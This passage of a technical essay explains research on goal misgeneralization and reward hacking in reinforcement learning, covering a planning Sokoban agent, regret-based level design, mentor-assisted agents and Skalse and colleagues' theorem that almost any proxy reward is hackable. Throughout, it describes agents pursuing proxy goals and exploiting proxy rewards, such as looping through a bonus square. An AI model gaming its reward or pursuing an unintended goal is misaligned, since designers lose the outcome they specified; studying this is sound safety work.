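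In the network's last layer, edits to the agent's own route succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. Edits to a box's route succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. In the first layer, the box edits succeeded only 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random patterns. The plan representations emerged during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

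This is strong evidence that the network represents a plan and acts on it. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives is weaker, because it comes mostly from selected examples of routes that appeared and then changed. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of agent at the research organization FAR.AI. They found that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, apparently to gain time for computation. They called their evidence for a plan conclusive, but found very little evidence of search inside the network. They could not find several plans represented at the same time, or any mechanism that compared the plans' values.

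A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues at FAR.AI found some of the missing mechanism. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) showed that individual channels store the planned moves in each direction. Some of the network's weights extend a route square by square, and obstacles add negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. When there are two routes for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers disabled this suppression, both routes stayed active.

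The researchers concluded that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, and that this network is one. They also reported that although the reward function subtracts 0.1 for every step, the values the network internally assigns to routes don't reflect their length. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first. The researchers were able to exploit this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

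Whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer depends on what counts as an objective represented inside the system. The same numbers store the plan and determine which route the network chooses, so it has no separate objective that one could read off or replace. In slides on *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer but say they can identify only "sort of a value function". Bush and colleagues argue only that the agent plans, and leave open whether agents in general would learn to plan.

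The network pursues the goal its designers intended, which is to put the boxes on the targets, and its lack of preference for shorter routes is harmless. So even if it is a mesa-optimizer, it is not an example of the failure that made people worry about mesa-optimizers. The mouse network pursues an unintended goal, but nobody has shown that it plans.

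## Training against the worst case to prevent wrong goals

Moving the coin or the cheese during training can correct a wrong goal, but only if the designer has thought of the object's position as a possible proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training methods that search for informative levels automatically. Abdel Sadek began the project with Usman Anwar at Krueger's Cambridge lab in February 2024. When the paper appeared in 2025, Krueger was at Mila. Michael Dennis of Google DeepMind, who had led the earlier work on this kind of training, was also an author.

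Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over the training levels, so a mistake that lowers the return only in rare levels has little effect on the average. The alternative is to minimize the agent's worst-case regret, where regret is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets there. Leonard Savage proposed minimizing worst-case regret in 1951 as a general rule for decisions under uncertainty.

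### Levels that distinguish two goals

Write $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the true goal. The regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then classify levels by comparing the true goal with a proxy goal:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the true goal.
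- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there falls more than $C$ short of the best return under the true goal.

Suppose the true goal is the cheese and the proxy goal is the top left corner. A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go straight to the corner and stay there, which is perfect for the proxy goal and earns nothing. (If walls cut the cheese off completely, the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese lies, because no policy can earn anything.)

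Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment. Goal misgeneralization is most worrying when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

### What the theorems say

Real training rarely finds exactly the best policy, so both theorems allow an error $\varepsilon$. The first concerns average return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies

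$$V(\pi;\text{train}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\text{train}) - \varepsilon, \qquad V(\pi;\text{deploy}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\text{deploy}) - \beta C$$

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere and does so harmfully in the distinguishing levels. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$.

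The second theorem concerns worst-case regret. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that satisfies

$$\max_{\theta} G(\pi;\theta) \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(\pi;\text{deploy}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\text{deploy}) - \varepsilon$$

A policy that loses at most $\varepsilon$ in every level also loses at most $\varepsilon$ on average over any mixture of levels. Conversely, a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every mixture has a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$.

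Suppose 100 of 10,000 training mazes (1%) distinguish the goals, and a mouse that heads for the corner misses the cheese in all 100. Without discounting, getting the cheese always gives a return of 1, so the mouse's average return is 0.99. A training method that only gets within 0.01 of the best average could stop there. If 90% of mazes in deployment distinguish the goals, the same mouse averages 0.10.

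The mouse's worst-case regret, however, is 1, the highest possible. An adversary that chose the training mazes to maximize regret would use only the 100 distinguishing ones, and the mouse's average return would fall from 0.99 to 0. Even a mouse that got the cheese in 99 of those 100 mazes would have a worst-case regret of 1, because the adversary could choose the last maze every time.

This also shows why the theorems compare the two training methods less directly than they seem to. Both use the same $\varepsilon$, but being within 0.01 of the best return in every maze is a much stricter requirement than being within 0.01 on average. The proof of the second theorem doesn't use the proxy goal, and the theorem would rule out capability failures just as well. I think it is mainly useful for identifying what training should aim for, and whether a network can achieve that is an empirical question.

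The guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose in some levels a prize lies behind one of two identical doors, and the agent can open only one. Guessing gives a regret of 0.5, and no policy can do better in both versions. The worst-case objective then gives the agent no reason to reduce its regret below 0.5 in any other level, including those where the cheese is in plain view. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how learning then stagnates because the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret can't fall any further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the objective as that paper does could fix this.

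### How an adversary finds the informative levels

The easiest way for an adversary to ensure that the agent gets a low return is to make the level impossible. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that an adversary trained to minimize the agent's return therefore has an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals. Training the adversary to maximize regret avoids this because no agent can do well in an impossible maze, so the agent's regret there is 0.

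Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed the problem in their own mazes. When their adversaries minimized return, about 80% of stored levels were unsolvable under most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from.

Computing regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimated it by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the main one. A third network designs levels and is rewarded with the difference between the antagonist's return and the main agent's, so its reward is highest on levels that the antagonist can solve and the main agent can't. As the main agent improves, this network has to find harder levels. Dennis and colleagues called the general approach unsupervised environment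 design, in which a developer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm chooses the values.

Later methods often dispense with the antagonist and the level designer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of these:

1. Robust prioritized level replay generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each and stores the levels with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on stored levels. As *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) explains, replay selects among levels it has already encountered and creates none of its own.
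2. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used for training, and stores the results if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, edits could change the walls or the mouse's starting position but not the cheese's position, so they could copy a distinguishing level with variations but not create the first one.

In the example with 1% distinguishing mazes, a batch of 256 random mazes contains two or three. Ordinary training uses each of them once, along with more than 250 mazes in which aiming for the corner works just as well. Replay can keep them and use them again. The store in these experiments held 4,096 levels, so about 1,600 random batches would supply enough distinguishing mazes to fill it, and a full run generated roughly 12,000 batches. In practice the mixture shifts towards these mazes much sooner, because replay favours the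 levels with the highest estimated regret. Once the agent learns to get the cheese in them, their regret falls and other levels replace them.

The method's weak point is its regret estimate. The standard version takes the highest return the agent has achieved in a level and subtracts its current average return. If a mouse gets the cheese by accident once in five attempts, the estimate is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, which is correct (again ignoring discounting). But if it has never got the cheese, the estimate is $0 - 0 = 0$, although the true regret is 1. The method can therefore overlook the levels in which an agent pursues the wrong goal most consistently. To see how much this mattered, the researchers also ran versions with an oracle, a separate program that calculates the best possible return exactly.

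### The gridworld results

The three environments are simplified versions of the games that Langosco and colleagues used. Each is a grid of 13 by 13 squares, where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. In Cheese on a Dish, reaching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode, but only the cheese gives a reward. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on the distinguishing levels.

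| Environment | Goals mostly agree | Goals mostly differ | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents with ordinary training did well on the familiar kind of level, but in the others they went to the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys. The 2% that greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

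The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them were robust when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some were robust at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every share above zero. At the lowest share, 0.001%, a run in the cheese mazes would have generated about 16 distinguishing levels among 1.6 million, based on the published settings. Those levels and their edited copies were apparently enough to correct the goal.

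The comparison is slightly unfair to ordinary training. All methods updated the policy for the same number of steps, but the regret-based ones played additional episodes to evaluate levels, and a run in the cheese mazes took about 80 minutes instead of 40. The researchers therefore tested longer runs of ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million, so the extra computation doesn't explain the difference.

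The better methods still failed in several cases:

- In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the standard regret estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely gets a high return by chance, and the estimate of what is possible stays too low. Editing apparently made this worse by copying levels with misleading estimates. With the oracle, which checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests, the method worked.
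- Without the oracle, methods also failed when distinguishing levels were very rare. Replay with the standard estimate was the least robust overall.
- With no distinguishing levels at all, neither replay nor the main version of ACCEL could find any. When the researchers allowed edits to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented the failure even then.
- Some agents had blind spots. In a test with 122 cheese positions in one maze, they failed to get the cheese in certain places although they succeeded in most others.

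The result for Cheese on a Dish also depends on how the researchers encoded the objects for the network. They encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they encoded both once, even ordinary training was somewhat robust at small shares. More copies of the dish made ordinary training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The share that ordinary training needs therefore depends partly on the network's inductive bias.

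### Can one generate the right levels and reward them correctly?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the adversary can search a space containing levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, but not that the designer knows the proxy goal. If the level generator has no setting for the cheese's position, the adversary can't move the cheese. The designer still has to make the generator flexible enough, but doesn't need to suspect the corner in particular, which is an advantage over adding random cheese positions by hand.

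*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related limit. Two goals can have the same optimal policies in every training situation but differ greatly elsewhere. In that case, a training method that could return any capable agent that is optimal in training may return one that pursues the wrong goal. The proof uses an agent that is good at the wrong goal everywhere. Better optimization doesn't help because this agent is already optimal in training.

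For real tasks, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to simulators and to models that generate environments. The range of such generators is growing. In *COvolve* (2026), for instance, language models write both the environments and the policies in a two-player zero-sum game. This could produce situations that no list of adjustable settings would include, but it may still miss important ones.

Regret is also hard to estimate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. It instead favours levels with high "learnability", which the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. Learnability would probably have the same weakness as the standard regret estimate, since a mouse that always ignores the cheese never solves the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew of no study of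 learnability for goal misgeneralization. They hope that more capable AI systems will also make better adversaries, which is plausible for finding rare levels.

They also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, and a better adversary would not help with that. This is easy to check in a gridworld, but reward functions for harder tasks are often flawed, and errors are more likely to go unnoticed in unusual situations. Suppose a programming mistake gives a return of 5 for standing in a dead end that exists in one maze out of 100,000. This would hardly affect ordinary training. But a regret-seeking adversary measures regret with the same faulty function, so a mouse that properly fetches the cheese would have a regret of 4 in that maze. The adversary would keep choosing the maze until the mouse learned to stand in the dead end.

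The method therefore amplifies whatever the reward function favours in rare cases, even if the designer didn't intend it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain there and encourage the agent to act safely.

### Asking an expert, and other remedies

An agent that can't train on distinguishing levels might still recognize an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent had trained with the coin always at the right end. In levels with the coin placed randomly, it could ask for its next move from an expert, another agent that had trained on such levels.

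At first, the agent asked an expert for help whenever it was unusually uncertain about its next move. This raised its reward even when it rarely asked, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking when a program detected an unusual observation worked better. Asking at random moments did about as well as using the detector and clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty. Random requests often come early in a level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin.

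To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. The controller given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. That may be slightly too strong, because Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin made a small difference to their agents. But the results do suggest that the agent asked too late because in training it never needed to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

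Regret-based training would give the agent a reason to notice the coin, but it needs levels that distinguish getting the coin from pursuing the wrong goal. Asking for help doesn't require such levels in advance, but it does require an expert who is available when needed and an agent that can tell when it needs help.

Another option is to make the policy readable, so that a person can spot a wrong goal before deployment. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) demonstrates this with a decision-tree policy in a gridworld where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. A person reading the tree could see that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. The agent got stuck when the levels changed, so by Langosco and colleagues' definition this looks more like a capability failure than a wrong goal. A tree that could play CoinRun from raw pixels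 would probably be much harder to read.

Developers can also describe the task to the agent in words. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, a reward for reaching it fits two goals, getting the cheese and going to the corner. The instruction "get the cheese" specifies the first. But if the agent receives the same instruction in every training episode, it can ignore the words and go to the corner. The instructions have to vary enough for the agent to learn what they mean, so this approach also relies on varied training, although the variety can come from other tasks.

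Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, use a language model more like an adversary. It analyses the agent's policy during training and proposes situations in which the agent might fail. The agent then acts in those situations, and a reward model learns from the language model's preferences about the results. This method uses the language model's knowledge of what could go wrong instead of searching for high regret, which might help where regret is hard to estimate. But the reward also comes from the language model's judgements, so its mistakes about what the designer wants would carry over into the agent's training.

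## The 2022 definition of reward hacking and its impossibility theorem

Searching for unusual levels only helps if the reward is correct in them, and designers often have to use a proxy reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that almost any difference between a proxy and the true reward allows an agent to improve on the proxy while getting worse on the true reward, at least among the policies that reinforcement learning normally searches through.

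Joar Skalse was at the University of Oxford, Nikolaus Howe at Mila, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Krueger at Cambridge. They published the paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, whose proceedings list it as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. An earlier workshop version used "gaming" throughout, but the mathematics is the same under either name. In a footnote to that version, Skalse and colleagues explain that some people use "reward hacking" more broadly, to include reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward. The NeurIPS version treats tampering as a special case of hacking, because a reward function could penalize tampering if the state recorded its effects.

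### Hackable pairs of reward functions

The theory depends on visit counts. The visit count of an action in a state is how often a policy is expected to take it there, with later steps discounted:

$$F^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)\right]$$

To get a policy's expected return $J$, one multiplies each visit count by its reward and adds up the results:

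$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Take the three-by-three grid again, with a discount factor of 0.9, a true reward of 10 for the coin, and a proxy that adds a bonus of 2 for each entry into the middle square. Only two kinds of event matter here:

| Policy | Discounted entries into the middle | Discounted coins | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin through the middle | 0.9 | 0.729 | 7.29 | 9.09 |
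| Step in and out of the middle forever | 4.74 | 0 | 0 | 9.47 |

Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Otherwise they are unhackable. The two policies in the table are enough to make the true reward and the proxy hackable.

The definition doesn't depend on which policy is best. If the bonus is only 1, the best policy under the proxy fetches the coin. But an agent that steps in and out of the middle has a proxy return of 4.74, while one that wanders along the edge and takes 12 moves to reach the coin gets 3.14. Switching from wandering to stepping in and out would raise the proxy return and lower the true return to 0, so this pair of rewards is hackable too.

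Skalse and colleagues considered every pair of policies because nobody can reliably predict which policies deep reinforcement learning will go through during training or which one it will end with. They cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator.

They also define three special relationships:

- Two reward functions are *equivalent* on a set of policies if they put the policies in the same order.
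- A reward function is *trivial* if every policy in the set has the same return.
- $R_2$ is a *simplification* of $R_1$ if it keeps all the ties in $R_1$'s ordering, never reverses a strict ranking, and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie.

A pair of rewards is unhackable if the two are equivalent or if either one is trivial. Both cases are of little use to a designer, because an equivalent proxy already contains the whole true ordering and an agent can't learn anything from a trivial one. The remaining question is whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

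### The cleaning robot

In the paper's main example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight deterministic policies. A reward function assigns a number to each room, in that order, and the robot's return is the sum for the rooms it cleans. A designer might try to simplify the true reward by leaving out rooms or by ignoring differences between them:

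| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No | A higher proxy return never means fewer clean rooms |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Yes | The attic alone has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1; the other two rooms have 0 and 2 |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Yes | The attic and bedroom have a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2.5; the kitchen alone has 1 and 3 |

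In the first row, a plan with a higher proxy return than another includes at least one more of the attic and bedroom. The kitchen can cancel that advantage but can't outweigh it, so the plan's true return is at least as high as the other's.

In the last row, cleaning the whole house is the best plan under both rewards. The proxy causes trouble only if the robot has to choose, for example because it has time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms.

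Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any single remaining detail. In general, though, the designer has to check that the true and proxy rewards never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. That is easy with three rooms, which allow eight policies, but 20 rooms would allow more than a million.

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe in this example, but it isn't formally a simplification of [1, 1, 1], because it breaks the true reward's tie between the attic and the kitchen. Replacing a true reward of [1, 2, 4] with [0, 2, 4] would be a simplification. The eight plans have different true returns, from 0 to 7, and the proxy groups them into four tied pairs without reversing any ranking. In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues picture the eight plans as the corners of a cube, which such a simplification flattens into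 a square.

An unhackable proxy can also be insufficient. The proxy [1, 1, 0] gives a robot no incentive to make the house worse, but the robot can get the highest possible proxy return without ever cleaning the kitchen.

### The impossibility theorem

The safe proxies in the table stop being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. A robot that cleans the attic half the time, and otherwise does nothing, has a return of 0.5 under both. The second robot is better under the proxy and worse under the true reward, so the pair is hackable.

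The central theorem generalizes this to every environment with finitely many states and at least two (but finitely many) actions. It concerns stationary policies, which choose actions using only the current state, and sets of policies that contain an open set. Roughly, this means that the set includes some policy whose action probabilities one can all adjust slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. The set of all stationary policies qualifies. The theorem is then:

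> If a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on it are equivalent on it.

The result is surprising because a proxy can respect the true ranking of every state and still be hackable. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a true reward shaped like a bell curve and a proxy shaped like a step. In the following version, with invented numbers, the agent stands at B and can stay there or move to A or C:

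| | A | B | C | A or C with equal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Proxy | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The proxy changes the ranking only by making B and C equal. But the gamble is better than staying at B under the true reward (5 versus 3) and worse under the proxy (2.5 versus 5). Once an agent can gamble, the proxy has to preserve the sizes of the differences between outcomes as well as the order of the outcomes.

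Geometrically, each policy's visit counts are a point in space, and each reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction that increases its return. If two arrows point in different directions, there is always a step that increases one return and decreases the other. Only arrows that point the same way avoid this, and they rank all policies identically.

The abstract of the proceedings version says that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This omits the theorem's exception for equivalent rewards, such as the same rewards doubled. Potential shaping, a 1999 technique that Skalse and colleagues use in their proofs, also produces equivalent rewards, though less obviously. In the grid, the designer could add a bonus of 1.8 for entering the middle square and a penalty of 2 for leaving it. The penalty comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to $0.9 \times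 2 = 1.8$, which cancels the bonus. Stepping in and out forever now has a return of zero, and the route to the coin still has a return of 7.29.

### Proof by mixing the best and worst policies

The proof is short if policies can have memory. Suppose two non-trivial rewards, $R_1$ and $R_2$, are unhackable. Then some policy $\pi^*$ is best under both. To find it, take the policies that are best under $R_1$ and pick one with the highest return under $R_2$. Any policy that did better under $R_2$ would have to do worse under $R_1$, which would make the rewards hackable. By the same reasoning, some policy $\pi_\perp$ is worst under both.

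Now let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that follows $\pi^*$ for the whole episode with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise follows $\pi_\perp$. Its return under either reward is

$$J_i(\pi_\lambda) = \lambda J_i(\pi^*) + (1-\lambda) J_i(\pi_\perp)$$

For any policy $\pi$, one of these mixtures, $\pi_\alpha$, has the same return as $\pi$ under $R_1$, and one, $\pi_\beta$, has the same return as $\pi$ under $R_2$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ has a higher return than $\pi$ under one reward and a lower return under the other.

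Suppose returns range from 0 to 10 under $R_1$ and from 0 to 100 under $R_2$, and $\pi$ gets 3 and 70. Then $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.7. The mixture with $\lambda = 0.5$ gets 5 and 50, which is better than $\pi$ under $R_1$ and worse under $R_2$. If two rewards are unhackable, $\alpha$ must therefore equal $\beta$ for every policy, which makes the rewards equivalent.

A stationary policy can't do this mixing, because it has no memory of which policy was drawn at the start. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent in a hallway. Mixing "always go left" with "always go right" sends the agent steadily to one end or the other. Mixing the action probabilities instead makes the agent choose a direction afresh at every step, so it wanders back and forth and has different visit counts.

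The proof for stationary policies therefore works with the visit counts directly:

1. Consider policies that take every action with some probability in every state. They visit every state that can be reached, and the paper assumes that all of them can. One can recover such a policy from its visit counts, since the probability of an action is its count divided by the total count for that state. Different policies thus have different visit counts, and a standard theorem in topology implies that an open set of policies fills an open region of visit counts. From any point in that region, one can move a short way in every direction in which visit counts can vary.
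2. Through each point runs a flat surface of points with the same return under $R_1$, and another for $R_2$. If the two surfaces were different, some nearby point would have a higher return under one reward and a lower return under the other. For unhackable rewards, the surfaces must coincide.
3. Because returns are linear in visit counts, the surfaces are parallel everywhere. Any two policies that tie under one reward therefore also tie under the other, even if they are far from the open region. Unhackable rewards with exactly the same ties must have the same ordering.

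In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) derive the same theorem about reward functions as a special case of a result about agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. They ask when one policy can look better than another in the model but be worse in reality. The stationary proof doesn't carry over, because a policy has different visit counts in the model and in the real environment. They instead look at how small changes to a policy affect its return in the model and its return in the real environment, and show that some change raises one and lowers the other unless the two always rise together.

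### Why near-optimal policies don't help

The theorem still applies when only policies whose return is within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best are considered. Skalse and colleagues consider this restriction because one could argue that a competent learning algorithm would never end up with a bad policy. A policy slightly more random than the best one is still within the margin, and so is every policy close enough to it, so the near-optimal policies also contain an open set. A smaller margin makes this set smaller, but the theorem doesn't depend on its size.

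The cleaning robot shows how much can go wrong near the optimum. With a true reward of [1, 1, 1] and a proxy of [1, 1, 0], the highest proxy return is 2. Compare two robots within 0.1 of it:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the whole house 95% of the time, otherwise do nothing | 1.9 | 2.85 |
| Always clean the attic and bedroom, never the kitchen | 2 | 2 |

Moving from the first policy to the second gains 0.1 under the proxy but loses 0.85 under the true reward. Even with a margin as narrow as 0.001, the loss could be almost 1.

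If the margin is exactly 0, the remaining policies all tie under the proxy, so the pair is unhackable. But this doesn't guarantee the higher true return, since it can still be either 2 or 3.

The theorem also holds when policies must be nearly deterministic, as long as they keep a little randomness. It therefore covers agents that explore by occasionally trying other actions, as most do during training.

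### Finite sets of policies

The theorem doesn't cover finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. For such sets, Skalse and colleagues state that for any reward function $R_1$ there is a non-trivial $R_2$ that is unhackable with respect to $R_1$ but not equivalent to it.

The proof gradually changes $R_1$ into $-R_1$, which reverses every ranking, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Two policies must tie before they can swap places. The reward function at the first tie reverses none of $R_1$'s rankings, so it is unhackable with respect to $R_1$, but the tie means it isn't equivalent to $R_1$.

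This isn't always possible under the original theorem's condition that at least two policies have different visit counts. With exactly two policies, every reward function either agrees with $R_1$, reverses it or is trivial. Bhamidipaty and colleagues noticed the gap and added the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. They call the correction minor and say the condition is easy to satisfy in practice.

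#### The two-state example

An environment with two states, 0 and 1, shows what unhackable rewards look like for deterministic policies. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, each action moves it to the state it chooses, and the discount factor is 0.5. The four policies have these visit counts:

| Policy | From 0 to 0 | From 0 to 1 | From 1 to 0 | From 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
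| Always go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

There are 24 ways to rank four policies without ties, but Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only 12 of them. The table shows why. Adding the first and last rows gives the same numbers as adding 1.5 times the second row and 0.5 times the third, so every reward function satisfies

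$$J(\text{go to 0}) + J(\text{go to 1}) = 1.5\,J(\text{stay}) + 0.5\,J(\text{switch})$$

For example, "go to 0" and "go to 1" can't both be better than the other two policies, because the left side would then be larger than the right.

The visit counts differ in only two independent directions, so for the purpose of ranking policies a reward function is just an arrow in a plane. If one turns the arrow through a full circle, each of the six pairs of policies changes order twice. That makes 12 changes, with 12 strict orderings between them. At each change, one pair ties. (The workshop version counts these 12 orderings with ties as well, and so gives a total of 24 realizable orderings.)

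Each strict ordering lies between two ties, so a designer can simplify it in exactly two ways. Take the ordering in which "go to 0" is worst, followed by "stay", "go to 1" and "switch". Rewards of 0, 3, 2 and 1 for the four moves in the table give returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5, so the two worst policies tie and the rest of the order stays the same. Another reward function can make the two best policies tie, but none can make the middle two tie without changing the order or making all four equal.

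Once there is a tie, no further simplification is possible in this environment, because turning the arrow at all would break the tie. The paper's third theorem generalizes this. Let $D$ be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and $k$ the number of those directions along which existing ties already fix the return. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

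$$k \le D - 2$$

Here $D$ is 2, so a reward function with no ties has a simplification, but one with a tie ($k = 1$) does not. The published condition counts independent visit-count vectors instead of differences between them. In this example, that gives 3 instead of 2 and wrongly implies that a reward function with a tie has a simplification.

For infinite policy sets that contain no open set, whether a proxy is hackable can depend on which policies the set includes. Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 3, 2 and 1, and proxy returns of 1, 0 and 0. If the agent can use A or any mixture of B and C, the proxy is a simplification. If it can also mix A with B or A with C, the proxy is hackable. A mixture of 40% A and 60% C then has a higher proxy return than one of 20% A and 80% B (0.4 versus 0.2) but a lower true return (1.8 versus 2.2).

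The positive results offer little practical help. Training adjusts a policy network's probabilities in tiny steps. A computer can store only finitely many such networks, but they are so close together that a proxy noticeably different from the true reward would almost certainly rank some pair of them in the opposite order. The finite theorem guarantees a proxy whose ranking differs from the true reward's by one tie, and that proxy may be nearly as complicated as the true reward.

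### Hackable does not mean hacked

The theorem proves that a bad change of policy exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0.9]. Switching from always cleaning just the kitchen to cleaning just the attic 95% of the time raises the proxy return from 0.9 to 0.95 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.95, so the pair is hackable. But the two returns never differ by more than 0.1, so no change that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by more than that. The definition puts this proxy in the same category as one that ignores the kitchen completely.

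Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". They suggest ignoring disagreements below some size, or counting how many pairs of policies the two reward functions rank in opposite orders. Later papers proposed weaker definitions, including *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024).

They see a bigger problem in the definition's symmetry. It treats a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as just as much of a problem as the reverse. Their example is a dishwashing robot that could, in principle, solve climate change. Doing so would score badly on clean dishes and very well on what people care about, so the definition classes the dishwashing reward as hackable. But the robot is very unlikely to start by solving climate change and then switch to washing dishes.

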